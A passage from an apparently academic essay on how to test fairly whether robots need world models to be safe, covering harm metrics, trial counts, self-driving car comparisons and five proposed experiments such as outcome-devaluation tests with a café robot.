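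The fault may be fixable. GE-Sim 2.0 held up much better over long sequences; its score fell only from 73.86 to 63.33. Training on failures could help too. When Zhong and colleagues removed failed attempts from their training data, their system's collision rate roughly doubled, rising by three percentage points. But for many of the worst outcomes, such as burns, engineers can't collect real failures and have to rely on simulators.

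Adding more examples of failure to the training data won't help when the camera can't show the difference that matters, as with the full and nearly empty pans described earlier.

### Predicting and assuring

As Zou objected, a model that predicts well doesn't by itself justify engineers' confidence that a robot is safe. Calibration partly addresses this objection. A risk estimate is well calibrated if, among movements given a 70% chance of collision, about 70% collide. When Zhong and colleagues added a calibration term to their training, the average gap between estimated and actual collision rates fell from 14 percentage points to 4. The model's ability to rank movements by risk hardly changed, so good ranking doesn't guarantee reliable probabilities.

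An average error of 4 points is still too large for rare harms. If the bound is one injury per 1,000 movements, a robot can't use an estimate that is off by 4 points to judge whether a movement meets it. The researchers also warn that calibration can fail in a new building or under new lighting, where a household robot would need it most. An engineer needs separate evidence that the estimates still hold in those conditions before relying on them.

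### From useful to necessary

Better results with a world model would be evidence that robots need one in practice only if robots without one still failed after skilled engineers had done their best. The driving experiment used an agent that nobody had trained to drive. SafeVLA was a more serious attempt to do without a world model, and it almost matched SafeDojo on unfamiliar layouts.

If robots without a world model reached a collision rate that more training couldn't lower, that would be a useful sign that they need one. Suppose engineers repeatedly double these robots' training data. If the collision rate falls from 8% to 4%, 2% and 1%, a world model may only reduce the amount of data needed. If it falls from 8% to 5%, 4.2% and 4% while the rate for robots with a world model keeps dropping, the case that safe robots need one becomes much stronger. None of these experiments reports collision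 rates over repeated doublings of the training data.

Failures of existing world models show that not every world model makes a robot safe, but they aren't evidence that a robot can be safe without one. For example, a robot that spills oil because its model missed a failed grasp might have been safe with a better model and just as dangerous with none.

The factory arm with a laser scanner is stronger evidence than any of these comparisons about whether safe robots need world models in controlled workspaces. Nobody has demonstrated a robot without a world model working safely in an ordinary kitchen with a child in it, but these experiments don't show a robot with one doing so either.

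## What a fair test must fix in advance

The claim that safe robots need world models covers every useful robot. One safe, useful robot shown to lack the relevant model would refute it, but no number of trials can prove it, because an untested robot might be safe and useful without that model.

Even a refutation is never quite certain. The robot may have passed its trials by luck, its tasks may have been too easy to count as useful work, or its network may contain a model that nobody found. A defender can save the claim with any one of these explanations, so a skeptic has to rule out all three.

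Experiments can support the claim only for a stated range of tasks, hazards and resources. One such claim would be that, with at most 100,000 demonstrations and one onboard computer, nobody can build a robot that carries hot oil through unfamiliar kitchens, makes no predictions before it moves, and burns someone on fewer than one trip in 10,000. Repeated failures to build such a robot would support this claim, more strongly if the builders had wanted to succeed. It would therefore make sense for skeptics of the claim to build the robot without a world model and for believers to build the robot with one.

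### What counts as harm

Contacts differ too much in severity for a simple count to measure safety. The driverless taxi company Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported crashes neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. The figure leaves out crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The definition of a crash matters too. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of American car insurers, reviewed 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles and estimated that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

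Researchers can weight each type of injury and add up the results, but which robot ranks as safer can depend on the weights. Suppose that over the same number of trips one robot causes 200 minor burns and one serious burn, and another causes 50 minor burns and three serious ones. If a serious burn counts as much as 10 minor ones, the totals are 210 and 80, and the second robot is safer. If it counts as much as 100, the totals are 300 and 350, and the first robot is safer. The ranking changes at a weight of 75, so the researchers have to choose the weight before they see the counts.

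Testers also have to decide whose injuries count, and for how long after the robot acts. *Data*, an article on Tucson.com, describes a death in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another car. Waymo's method counts the worst injury to anyone in the crash, whoever was at fault. A rule that counted only injuries the car caused would probably leave this death out. In a kitchen, testers would have to decide whether to count an injury to a person who slips on spilled oil an hour after the robot has gone back to its charger.

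The method of detecting collisions can also introduce errors. Some navigation software records a collision when the agent tries to move forward but stays in place. Pham and colleagues point out that this method misses collisions in which the agent keeps moving by sliding along the wall.

### Minimum task performance

A robot that never moves harms almost nobody, so a safety record should count only if the robot also completes some minimum share of its tasks. Builders can usually trade safety against task completion. For example, a robot with a safety critic does less harm and less work when its builders lower the danger score at which it refuses to move. Researchers should set the minimum before the test, because afterward they could choose one that their preferred robot happens to meet.

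Harm per attempt is a misleading measure because a robot can lower it by refusing tasks. Suppose two robots are each assigned 10,000 deliveries. One completes 95% and burns 20 people, while the other completes 50% and burns 12. The second robot burns fewer people per attempt but more per completed delivery. It burns 24 people per 10,000 completed deliveries, compared with 21 for the first.

A robot can also meet an overall minimum while refusing every trip with a full pan, so that its safety record comes only from the easier trips. The minimum should so apply separately to each type of task, including tasks where doing nothing causes harm, such as taking oil off a lit burner. The test should also include some tasks that no robot could do safely, and count refusing them as a success.

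One defensible minimum is a fixed fraction, perhaps 80%, of what a person achieves operating the same robot by remote control. The person's result shows what the robot's hardware can do, so hardware limits can't explain a failure to reach the minimum.

### Equal resources

If the robot with a world model does better, researchers need to know that the model is the reason. Yu lists several rival explanations for such results: extra pretraining data, extra supervision from future video frames, a network design that suits the task better, and a system that is easier to train. The published comparisons already suffer from confounds of this kind. The two robots should therefore share the following:

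| What both robots get | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| The same recordings, including any trials of movements that demonstrators avoid | The world model wins because its builders tried more movements |
| About the same total number of network parameters | A larger policy without a world model might have done as well |
| The same computer and the same deadline for each movement | The planner gets a second to think while the simulated kitchen stands still |
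| The same safety labels, such as records of which spills burned someone | The planner's guardrail cost contains information the other robot never received |
| The same speed caps, force limits and protective stops | The engineers' own knowledge explains the difference |

A test can't always put both robots on equal terms. A video model can learn from millions of clips of people cooking, which contain no robot movements for behavior cloning to copy. Excluding the clips removes one of the main practical advantages of world models, but including them gives one robot far more training data. The best solution is probably to run both versions. The first would show whether prediction helps with the same data, and the second whether it lets engineers use data they would otherwise waste.

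The robots need equal amounts of training data only if the test is meant to compare them. If a robot without a world model passes the test, that refutes the claim of practical necessity even if the robot learned from ten times as much data as its rival, as long as that much data is realistic to collect.

### Checking that the model is absent

Yu proves that for every WAM there is a policy that maps observations directly to actions and behaves identically. Observers therefore can't tell from a robot's movements alone whether it makes predictions before it acts. Inspectors need access to its code and training records, and what they look for depends on which version of the claim they are testing.

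To test LeCun's version, inspectors would check that no part of the running software estimates the results of a proposed movement. A robot like Fast-WAM would pass, since it predicts only during training. If it also proved safe and useful, LeCun's version would be wrong, but robots might still need a world model learned during training.

The trained-in version is harder to test. Inspectors would have to examine the training history of every pretrained network in the robot, and any network trained on internet text may already have a weak world model. Engineers could train a network from scratch, but its failures might then come from a general lack of knowledge rather than the lack of a world model.

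To test the encoded version, inspectors would fix the largest allowed error, then try to recover transition probabilities from the robot's choices. They should first try the procedure on a robot that certainly has a model, because a procedure that never finds anything would clear every robot. They also need to guard against detecting a model that isn't there. When Gao and colleagues probed a network for information about which movements would succeed, they shuffled the outcomes among the candidate movements and fitted the probe again. If a probe does equally well on shuffled outcomes, its original result is not evidence that the network contains that information.

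The two sides need to agree beforehand whether a safety critic counts as a world model, because this is the case most likely to cause a dispute. Wang, Cheng and colleagues include a critic in their survey only if it evaluates predicted or imagined events, or the model's uncertainty, and not just the current observation. But their formal definition also allows a world model to predict only "rewards and values" without describing the scene, and a critic that scores a proposed movement comes close to that. If a robot with a critic passed the test, each side could cite the same survey.

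### Hazards that training left out

The structural argument is most persuasive for dangers the robot has never encountered, so the test needs hazards that are absent from the training data. The robot should also have no way to recognize these hazards except by working out their physical consequences. If a hot pan always glows red, for example, a robot can learn to avoid red things without working out that the pan would cause a burn.

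A suitable hazard is a mug resting against a chopping board with a knife on its far end, and researchers could build two versions of the scene. In one, the board reaches the edge of the table, so pushing the mug sends the knife off. In the other, the board stops 20 centimeters short and the push is harmless. A robot that avoids knives would refuse to push in both scenes and fall short of the minimum task performance, while one that ignores knives would push in both and drop the knife in one. To do well, the robot must respond to where the board ends.

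The robot's camera images must show which push is dangerous, or no robot could pass. Researchers can check this by asking people to identify the dangerous push from the same images. Someone other than the robot's builders should design the scenes and keep them secret. For networks trained on most of the internet, the designers may have to invent mechanisms, such as a tray that tips when someone lifts the pan beside it.

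A thousand pushes against the same chopping board test only one hazard. *Physical AI* similarly argues that when results vary mainly from site to site, adding test sites may be more useful than adding retrained copies of the robot.

### How many trials

If a robot carrying pans harms someone on a fraction p of its trips, its chance of completing N independent trips without harm is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/N, which is the highest harm rate still plausible at 95% confidence after N trips without harm. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trips without harm (29,956 exactly), or about 1,000 hours if each trip takes two minutes.

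One burn raises the requirement to about 47,000 trips, and a second raises it to about 63,000. A robot whose true burn rate is half the bound has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trips without a burn. A clean record would therefore be strong evidence for a counterexample, but one or two burns wouldn't show that the robot is unsafe.

Comparing two robots takes a different calculation. To detect a difference between harm rates p₁ and p₂, each robot needs about

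n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials. The factor 7.85 corresponds to 5% significance and 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. (For telling success rates of 60% and 70% apart, the formula comes within three trials of the 356 given in *Physical AI*.)

| Harm rates to tell apart | Trials per robot |
|---|---|
| 20% and 2% | about 44 |
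| 2% and 1% | about 2,300 |
| 2 in 10,000 and 1 in 10,000 | about 235,000 |

Robotics experiments are usually much smaller. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, uses 10 trials per task, so a 50% success rate is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. *RoboLab* recommends at least 100 trials for finer comparisons. Of the 113 papers on robot hands reviewed in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), only 70 state how many real trials their main result is based on.

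Finding no significant difference between two robots doesn't show that they are equally safe. To show that, researchers have to name the largest difference they would ignore. If both robots really harm someone on 1% of trips, researchers need about 4,900 trips from each to show that the one without a world model is less than half a percentage point worse.

### The example of self-driving cars

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report in which Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. The death rate for American drivers was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. To show with 80% power that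 it was 20% better than human drivers, the fleet would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't show that the cars are safe before they go on sale.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates like RAND's use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't apply to the 275 million miles, which come from a different formula. It also has little effect on the 11 billion miles, because the cars would still have about 99 deaths over that distance, enough for the approximation to work well. It matters when the cars are much safer than human drivers. If they had 80% fewer injuries, RAND's formula would give only 2.5 million miles, over which we would expect less than one injury. An exact calculation gives about 8 million miles.

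Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which is close to RAND's lowest figure. But RAND's figure assumed no deaths, and one death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports that Waymo still hasn't driven far enough to analyze fatal crashes separately.

Waymo has much stronger evidence about less severe harm, because it is more common and the difference is large. By the company's count, its cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. The IIHS study, which covered about 50 million of those miles, independently found an 81% reduction. Small samples are still uninformative. According to Waymo (2026), its cars had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 5.4 million miles in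 Atlanta, where a typical driver would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. But a typical driver would also have had none about 30% of the time.

Waymo had to put its cars on public roads to drive these miles. The equivalent for a kitchen robot would be to sell it to families and count how many people it burned. The comparison with human drivers also doesn't show how much any world model in the cars contributed.

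### Getting more from each trial

Researchers need fewer trials if they concentrate on dangerous scenes. Suppose one trip in 500 involves a hazard and the other trips are harmless. A robot that causes harm in fewer than one in 20 hazardous scenes then causes harm on fewer than one trip in 10,000, and 59 trials without harm in such scenes are enough to show it. This works only if researchers know how common the hazards are and what they are. In an open setting nobody can list every hazard, so the 59 trials support a claim only about the listed ones.

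Testing both robots in identical scenes also makes a real difference easier to tell from chance. Suppose each robot makes 1,000 trips, and the first spills oil on 20 and the second on 10. If the scenes are unrelated, two equally safe robots would differ by at least this much about 7% of the time. Now suppose the scenes are identical, and eight of them lead both robots to spill. That leaves 14 scenes where only one robot spills, and the first robot is responsible for 12 of them. Two equally safe robots would produce a split at least that uneven only 1.3% of the time. Pham and colleagues use this method, known as McNemar's test. It works best in simulators, which can restart a scene exactly, although this takes care. Gao and colleagues, for example, had to save even the state of the stove flames.

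Trials that affect one another provide less information than the same number of independent trials. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated factory work, warns against treating jobs in the same run as independent, because a robot can do one job after another without the scene being reset, so each job starts from whatever the last one left behind. If a kitchen robot makes 100 trips per run and outcomes within a run have a correlation of just 0.05, 30,000 trips contain about as much information as 5,000 independent ones.

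Researchers can also stop early if the result is clear, but only with a test designed for it. Otherwise, checking repeatedly and stopping at a favorable moment produces false positives. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test that needs up to 32% fewer trials for the same reliability. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such methods to graded outcomes, which in a kitchen could be the amount of oil spilled.

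### Simulation and hardware

Only simulation can supply tens of thousands of trials without the risk of burning anyone. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 simulated test episodes with Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, and estimates 0.00416 crashes per mile, roughly 2,000 times the rate for human drivers. But the simulator gave the software the exact positions of surrounding vehicles, so the estimate excludes camera errors. The simulated traffic may also be harder or easier to drive in than real traffic.

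Testing in a simulator can favor a robot with a world model, because simulated objects usually follow a few regular equations and are easier to predict than real oil in a dented pan. If the world model was trained in the same simulator, it has learned those equations. In the driving experiment with Jev, forecasts from a copy of the simulator led to the fewest collisions in replayed highway traffic. A policy without a world model can also exploit a simulator's peculiarities, so researchers should test both robots in a second simulator with different physics.

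Fair tests also need trials on real robots. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* found only one result that links a measured error in a model's physics to success on a real robot. The most accurate model led to 8 successful grasps in 10 attempts, and the least accurate led to none. In other studies that identified why robots do worse outside the simulator, the cause was usually faulty perception or motors, not the physics of contact. Real trials should therefore use the robot's own cameras. A few dozen trials in staged scenes could confirm a difference between rates of 20% and 2%, but not between 2% and 1%.

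Instrumented dummies make such trials possible without injuries. A dummy arm with force and temperature sensors can stand beside the stove while the robot carries warm, dyed water. The sensors record where the water lands and how much there is, and researchers can use this to work out the burn that hot oil would have caused. They need to check that water spills as easily as hot oil does. A dummy is also a poor substitute for a child if it never reaches for the pan.

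Near misses are more common than injuries, so they provide evidence sooner. If a robot had 100 near misses for every burn, researchers could look for a near-miss rate of one in 100 instead of a burn rate of one in 10,000, and about 300 trips would be enough. But the ratio may differ between the two robots. A planner might pass 3 centimeters from a person's elbow because it correctly predicted that the elbow would stay still, while a robot that reacts to its sensors might pass at the same distance by luck. Researchers should therefore use dummies to measure the ratio separately for each robot, and give near misses little weight until then.

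### Registering the test in advance

Many of these choices could reasonably go either way, so it is tempting to settle them after seeing the results. If the robot without a world model passes, a defender of the structural argument can say that its network must contain one. If the robot with a world model fails, the defender can say that the model wasn't good enough to count. A skeptic whose robot fails can say that it needed more data.

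Researchers can prevent this by publishing the plan before they collect any data. Gao and colleagues did so for 24 tests of WAMs, registering the data, statistic and criterion for each. For example, they claimed that most of the apparent benefit of choosing among a WAM's own proposals was luck. They had committed to making that claim only if the upper confidence limit on the share of the benefit that was real fell below 50%, and it was 27%. They also froze the design of their selector before its final test.

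A plan for the kitchen robots would state which version of the claim is being tested, how to detect a world model, and whether a safety critic counts as one. It would also set the harm weights, the minimum task performance, the number of trials and the stopping rule. Each side would write down which result would change its mind.

The plan should include the code as well as a description of it. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* found two published systems whose settings contradicted their papers. One simulated joint noise over a range four times as wide as its paper stated. Similarly, a robot described as making no predictions could still contain a module that makes them.

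## Five tests and what each result would show

The five tests below are proposals. Each uses parts of published experiments, but none of those experiments measured harm in the way the test requires. For all five, researchers would fix the harm weights, minimum task performance and numbers of trials in advance. Tests 1 and 5 are meant to determine whether a robot can be safe without a world model. Tests 2, 3 and 4 are meant to determine whether a particular robot has a model and relies on it, which is easier to find out but is weaker evidence about what other robots need.

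### Test 1: Three matched robots

Engineers build three robots with the same body, training recordings, network size and time limit for each movement. The first learns only to copy the recorded movements. The second also learns to predict video during training, but predicts nothing when it acts. The third uses the second robot's trained network, but before it moves, it predicts the results of several possible movements and picks the best. Any difference between the second and third robots comes from using the model's predictions to choose movements.

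The robots work in a simulated kitchen with hazards that were not in their training, such as the mug, chopping board and knife from the earlier example. A smaller set of trials then uses real robot arms, with dummies in place of people. Both measure weighted harm per 10,000 completed tasks. If LeCun's version of the claim is right, only the third robot will stay under the bound. If the second robot does too, LeCun's version is wrong for these tasks. If the first does, the trained-in version is also wrong for them.

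Two more robots would make the results easier to interpret. One does the same computing as the third robot but receives predictions for a different scene, so it gets no useful information from them. This control matters because Zhou and colleagues found that random noise could provide most of the benefit of future frames. The other robot consults an exact copy of the simulator, as one version of the driving agent Jev did. If that robot is safe and the third isn't, the problem is the learned model rather than consulting a model at all.

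Yuan and colleagues have already compared robots like the first two with Fast-WAM, but they counted completed tasks, and none of their robots compared movements before acting. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested more varied conditions in *LIBERO-MAX*, running fourteen policies through 8,000 pairs of simulated episodes. Both episodes in a pair began with the same movements, then something changed in one of them, such as the position of the target or the camera.

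Every policy's success rate fell, by between 11.0 and 25.7 percentage points. The three that succeeded most often after the change were VLAs, the next two were WAMs, and the rest were in no consistent order. With noise added to the camera images, Fast-WAM's success rate fell from 43.4% to 0.3%, so training on video prediction alone doesn't prepare a robot for new conditions. But the policies also differed in size and training, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison can't show what prediction contributed.

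The main weakness of Test 1 is that the third robot uses only one world model. Wang, Gao and colleagues found that a model can predict recorded results well and still prefer the wrong action. If the third robot does badly, a defender of LeCun can reasonably ask for a better model. The robot with the copied simulator only partly addresses this objection, because nobody has an exact copy of a real kitchen.

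### Test 2: A change the camera can't see

Researchers change what an action leads to without changing how the scene looks, for example by hiding a weight in the base of a cup or putting clear polish on the floor. They tell the robot about the change, or let it experience the change once, harmlessly, and then give it a choice. A robot that predicts consequences can choose differently at once, like the model-based learner in the hot-oil example, while one that has only learned which movement goes with which scene should keep acting as before.

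Psychologists call the animal version of this test outcome devaluation. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. They then gave the experimental group an aversion to the lever food and the control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, but no food came, the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

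The test had to withhold food because otherwise a rat could have learned, by pressing and tasting, that the lever no longer produced anything it wanted. Instead, the rat had to combine two facts it had learned separately, that the lever produces this food and that this food is now unpleasant. The control group rules out the explanation that an aversion to any food makes rats press less. Later tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

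Rats that press out of habit behave differently. In *Stimulus control of habits*, those with an aversion to sucrose pressed as much as the others when pressing produced no sucrose. They pressed less than the others only in a test where pressing produced sucrose.

A negative result can be misleading. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained rats to perform two actions in order to get sucrose, then made them ill. The rats did less of the second action afterward, but they did less of the first only if they had tasted the sucrose again since the illness. Similarly, a robot might ignore a sentence about a slippery floor but respond when its own wheels slip. Researchers should try both before concluding that the robot has no world model.

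### Versions of the test for machines

*The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) adapted the idea for artificial agents. An agent learns that one goal is worth 4 points and another is worth 2. The researchers then restrict it to a small area around the first goal, where it learns that this goal is now worth only 1. When it then starts midway between the two, it should head for the other goal. In a small grid world, an agent that learned a model and replanned thoroughly did this from the first attempt, even if it had learned the model slowly. An agent without a model needed more training.

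But agents with world models can also fail. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) found that PlaNet and DreamerV2, two well-known agents that learn world models, adapted poorly to this kind of change. They also tested three simpler model-based agents in a grid world, and only one adapted. One of the other two updated its estimates only for its current location, and the other predicted two steps ahead assuming it would keep behaving as before. Both mostly moved back and forth and received no reward, while a model-free agent kept visiting the first goal and collected its 1 point. A robot whose planner accounts for only part of a change could likewise do worse than one that acts from habit.

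These tests change how much an outcome is worth, whereas a slippery floor changes which outcome follows an action. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) show that an agent can cope with the first kind of change but not the second. Their example is an agent that uses the successor representation, a stored record of how often each situation leads to every later one. If an outcome becomes worse, the agent can recalculate from this record at once, but if an action starts to lead somewhere else, the record is out of date. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, people show a similar difficulty. A safety test should include both kinds of change.

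Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Viable World Models*, built simulated scenes that would suit the second kind. In one, a robot arm pushes a freestanding wall along the same path each time, and the floor's friction determines whether the wall slides or topples. Vision-language models could name the relevant physical effects in such scenes, but often misjudged outcomes that depended on crossing a threshold. As with the full and nearly empty pans, the robot can't see the difference in friction, so in Test 2 the experimenters have to tell it about the change or demonstrate it.

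### Test 2 worked through: a robot carrying cups

The numbers in this example are invented. A café robot on wheels carries covered cups along an aisle. It can drive quickly, at 0.6 meters per second, or slowly, at 0.3. On one trip in 50, someone steps out in front of it, and the robot has 30 centimeters to stop. It earns 3 points for a quick trip and 2 for a slow one, and loses 100 for hitting someone.

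Stopping distance grows with the square of speed. On the normal floor, the robot takes 2 centimeters to stop from 0.2 meters per second. At 0.6 meters per second, three times as fast, it needs nine times the distance, or 18 centimeters. Driving fast is safe on this floor, and the trained robot does it on 95% of trips.

Then someone coats the aisle with a clear polish, and the researchers proceed as follows:

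1. The robot makes one stop from 0.2 meters per second in the empty aisle. It slides 5 centimeters instead of 2, and nothing bad happens.
2. The researchers save the robot's memory and settings at this point and start every test trip from them, so that it can't learn from one trip to the next.
3. The robot sets off with a cup. The researchers record its speed and end the trip before anyone steps out. Like the rats that got no food, the robot never experiences the result of its choice.

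The robot now needs 9 × 5 = 45 centimeters to stop from 0.6 meters per second, so at that speed it would hit anyone who stepped out. From 0.3 meters per second it needs about 11 centimeters. Driving fast is worth about 3 − 0.02 × 100 = 1 point and driving slowly about 2, so the robot should slow down.

A robot might also slow down because any slide makes it cautious. To check this, the researchers repeat the test with a milder polish that makes the robot slide 3 centimeters. Quick driving then needs 27 centimeters, which still fits, so the robot shouldn't slow down. They also test a 5-centimeter slide in a storeroom where the robot never carries cups. This condition corresponds to the rats' free food. The baseline is a normal stop in the aisle.

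The table shows the share of trips on which each kind of robot would drive quickly.

| Robot | Normal stop in the aisle | 3 cm slide in the aisle | 5 cm slide in the aisle | 5 cm slide in the storeroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts stopping distance correctly | 95% | 95% | 3% | 95% |
| Drives from habit | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Slows down after any slide | 95% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Predicts that three times the speed needs three times the distance | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

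A devaluation index can summarize the two right-hand columns in one number. *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility* gives this index for rats with two levers as the difference between presses on the two levers divided by their sum. For the robots, the index is (storeroom − aisle)/(storeroom + aisle), which is (95 − 3)/(95 + 3) = 0.94 for the first robot and zero for the other three.

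The robot in the last row has a world model and uses it. But the model predicts it will need 3 × 5 = 15 centimeters after the large slide, so the robot drives quickly and gets the same results as the robot with no model. Failing the test shows that a robot is dangerous after this change, but not that it lacks a model.

If the trips on the polished floor continued to the end, the robot that drives from habit would hit someone on 0.95 × 0.02 = 1.9% of them, and the first robot on 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.06%. Of these two, only the first robot meets a safety bound of one collision in 1,000 trips. The robot that slows down after any slide is just as safe, but it delivers cups slowly even when it doesn't need to. Researchers would need thousands of trips to measure a collision rate as low as 0.06%, but a few dozen are enough to tell a robot that drives quickly 95% of the time from one that does so 3%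 of the time.

To test a change in value, the researchers go back to the normal floor and raise the penalty for hitting someone to 20,000 points. Suppose that sensor faults cause a collision on one quick trip in 10,000 and one slow trip in 100,000. Quick driving is now worth 3 − 2 = 1 point and slow driving 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, so the robot should slow down. A robot that has only stored these two collision rates will do so. But on the polished floor, with the original penalty of 100, the same robot still uses the old rate, so it values quick driving at 3 − 0.01 = 2.99 points and doesn't slow down.

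### Controls and limits of Test 2

A simulated version could borrow its controls from Pakdamansavoji (2026), in *CALVIN-MAX*. That benchmark runs each case three times, with identical movements until the affected instruction begins. In one run nothing changes, in another the change is there when the instruction begins, and in the last it arrives while the robot is moving. The total effect splits exactly into two parts:

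(late change − no change) = (early change − no change) + (late change − early change).

The first part on the right is the loss from working in the changed world, and the second is the effect of timing. The distinction matters because the café robot may have queued its next movements before the floor becomes slippery, so it could briefly drive too quickly even if its model is correct.

Pakdamansavoji set the hypotheses before testing ten policies on 1,526 new cases each. Changes to what the robot saw, such as the lighting or camera angle, reduced task success by 5.4 percentage points less when they came midway through a run. For physical changes, such as a moved target or a push on the arm, timing made no detectable difference. The benchmark includes control runs in which nothing changes, and 283 of 293 reproduced the original run exactly. The tests measured task success, not harm, and most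 of the changes were visible to the robot.

The main weakness of Test 2 is that a robot can pass without predicting anything. If it trained on many floors, it may have learned to drive slowly after any slide longer than about 3.3 centimeters, which is the correct cutoff here. Van Seijen and colleagues also note that very different internal processes can produce similar behavior. Verbal warnings make the problem worse, because a network trained on text saying that people walk carefully on slippery floors may slow down when someone mentions one. Researchers can reduce the problem by using a demonstration or a bare measurement instead of words, and by testing a kind of change that the robot never met in training. They also need to inspect the code. If a robot passes and its code makes no predictions before it moves, that is evidence against LeCun's version.

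### Test 3: Altering the model in a working robot

In this test, researchers compare four copies of a café robot that uses a world model and works safely. They leave one copy unchanged, switch off the predictions in another while keeping its computing time the same, and alter the predictions in the other two. They then measure each copy's speed, collisions and completed deliveries.

If they halve the predicted stopping distances on the polished floor, the robot will predict that it can stop within 22.5 centimeters from 0.6 meters per second, so it should drive too fast and hit people. If they double the predictions on the normal floor, it will predict that it needs 36 centimeters and should drive unnecessarily slowly. Neither change should affect how well it grips a cup. These specific predictions matter because almost any damage can make a robot more dangerous, but damage is unlikely to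 make it drive too fast after one change and too slowly after the opposite one, without affecting its grip in either case.

The experiment with Jev is a partial precedent because it compared a driving agent with and without forecasts. Altering predictions in both directions and counting the harm is new. The earlier suggestion to remove a speed cap and count the harm applies the same test to the engineers' own knowledge.

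The test is harder to interpret when nobody built the world model deliberately. The usual check is to change a value inside the network and see whether the network acts as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that using this check to establish that an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning. The check relies on the agent adapting sensibly when someone changes its representation of the world, and they argue that assuming it will do so amounts to assuming it already has a causal world model.

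For example, researchers might find a value inside a VLA that tracks the floor's grip, and see the robot slow down when they lower it. They might then conclude that the robot predicts longer stopping distances on slippery floors. But a robot that had learned the rule "when grip is low, drive slowly" would do the same without representing any distance. If the robot had not slowed down, the researchers might have decided they had changed the wrong value and kept looking. In both cases, they would be assuming that the robot has a world model.

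The warning matters less for a planner whose engineers know where its model is. Switching the model off is a fair test of whether the robot's safety depends on it. For a VLA, researchers can reduce the risk by choosing the value in advance and predicting several effects of changing it, including some that the simple rule wouldn't produce.

The main weakness of Test 3 is that one robot's reliance on a world model doesn't show that every robot needs one. A robot designed around a planner may well become dangerous without it, while another robot with a good safety critic might never have needed a planner. The test is more informative if the robot stays safe and useful with its model switched off, because that would be a counterexample to LeCun's version.

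### Test 4: Extracting a model from a safe robot

In this test, researchers start with a robot that has met the harm bound and the minimum task performance. They give it a series of choices, such as the either-or goals used in the theorem by Richens and colleagues, and try to recover the effects of its actions from its choices. As controls, they use a robot with a known model and one that moves at random. They measure the error in the recovered probabilities, especially for dangerous events.

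Richens and colleagues have run this procedure only in a small artificial world, with agents that nobody had tested for safety. If the encoded version of the claim is right, the procedure should recover a reasonably accurate model from any safe, useful robot in an open setting. Success would fit that version, but it wouldn't show that the model made the robot safe.

Failure to recover a model is weak evidence that the robot lacks one, because the procedure assumes that the robot is competent at the goals it receives. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could learn a world model and still not be competent, for instance because it plans badly. The procedure might then miss knowledge that a probe of the network's internal activity would find. A safe robot may also fail to meet the assumption because it refuses goals that involve hurting people.

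Failing to find a model is weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose, for illustration, that the procedure finds a model in 60% of the robots that have one and wrongly reports one in 5% of those that don't. If we start with a 50% chance that a robot has a model, a positive result raises that chance to 92%, but a negative result lowers it only to 30%. Before running the test, researchers should estimate its detection and false-positive rates on robots whose designs they know.

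The robot's model may also be wrong. The café robot that expects to stop in 15 centimeters when it needs 45 doesn't encode the true effects of its actions. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure can recover an agent's own beliefs, accurate or not, if we assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't be used to show that the agent has one.

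### Test 5: An open challenge

The last test is a public contest to build the safest useful robot that makes no predictions before it moves. Entrants may use speed caps, force limits, reactive sensors and as much training data as they can realistically collect. Inspectors check their code. A stricter category excludes robots whose training included predicting physical change. The organizers also enter the best available robot that consults a world model. The tasks become wider at each level:

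1. Carry covered cups between marked places in a closed room with no people.
2. Carry them through a café with adults in it.
3. Carry open cups of hot tea in kitchens that the builders can study in advance.
4. Do the same in unfamiliar kitchens, with a moving dummy the size of a child.
5. Do the same after hidden changes, such as polished floors and weighted cups.

A robot's score is the highest level at which it stays under the harm bound and completes enough tasks. If the structural argument is right, robots without models should pass the early levels and fail around the fourth or fifth, while a robot with a good model continues. A skeptic expects both kinds to fail at about the same level, or the robots without models to go further. Organizers can remove weak entries with few trips, because a robot that hurts someone on 2% of trips has an 87% chance of doing so at least once in 100 trips.

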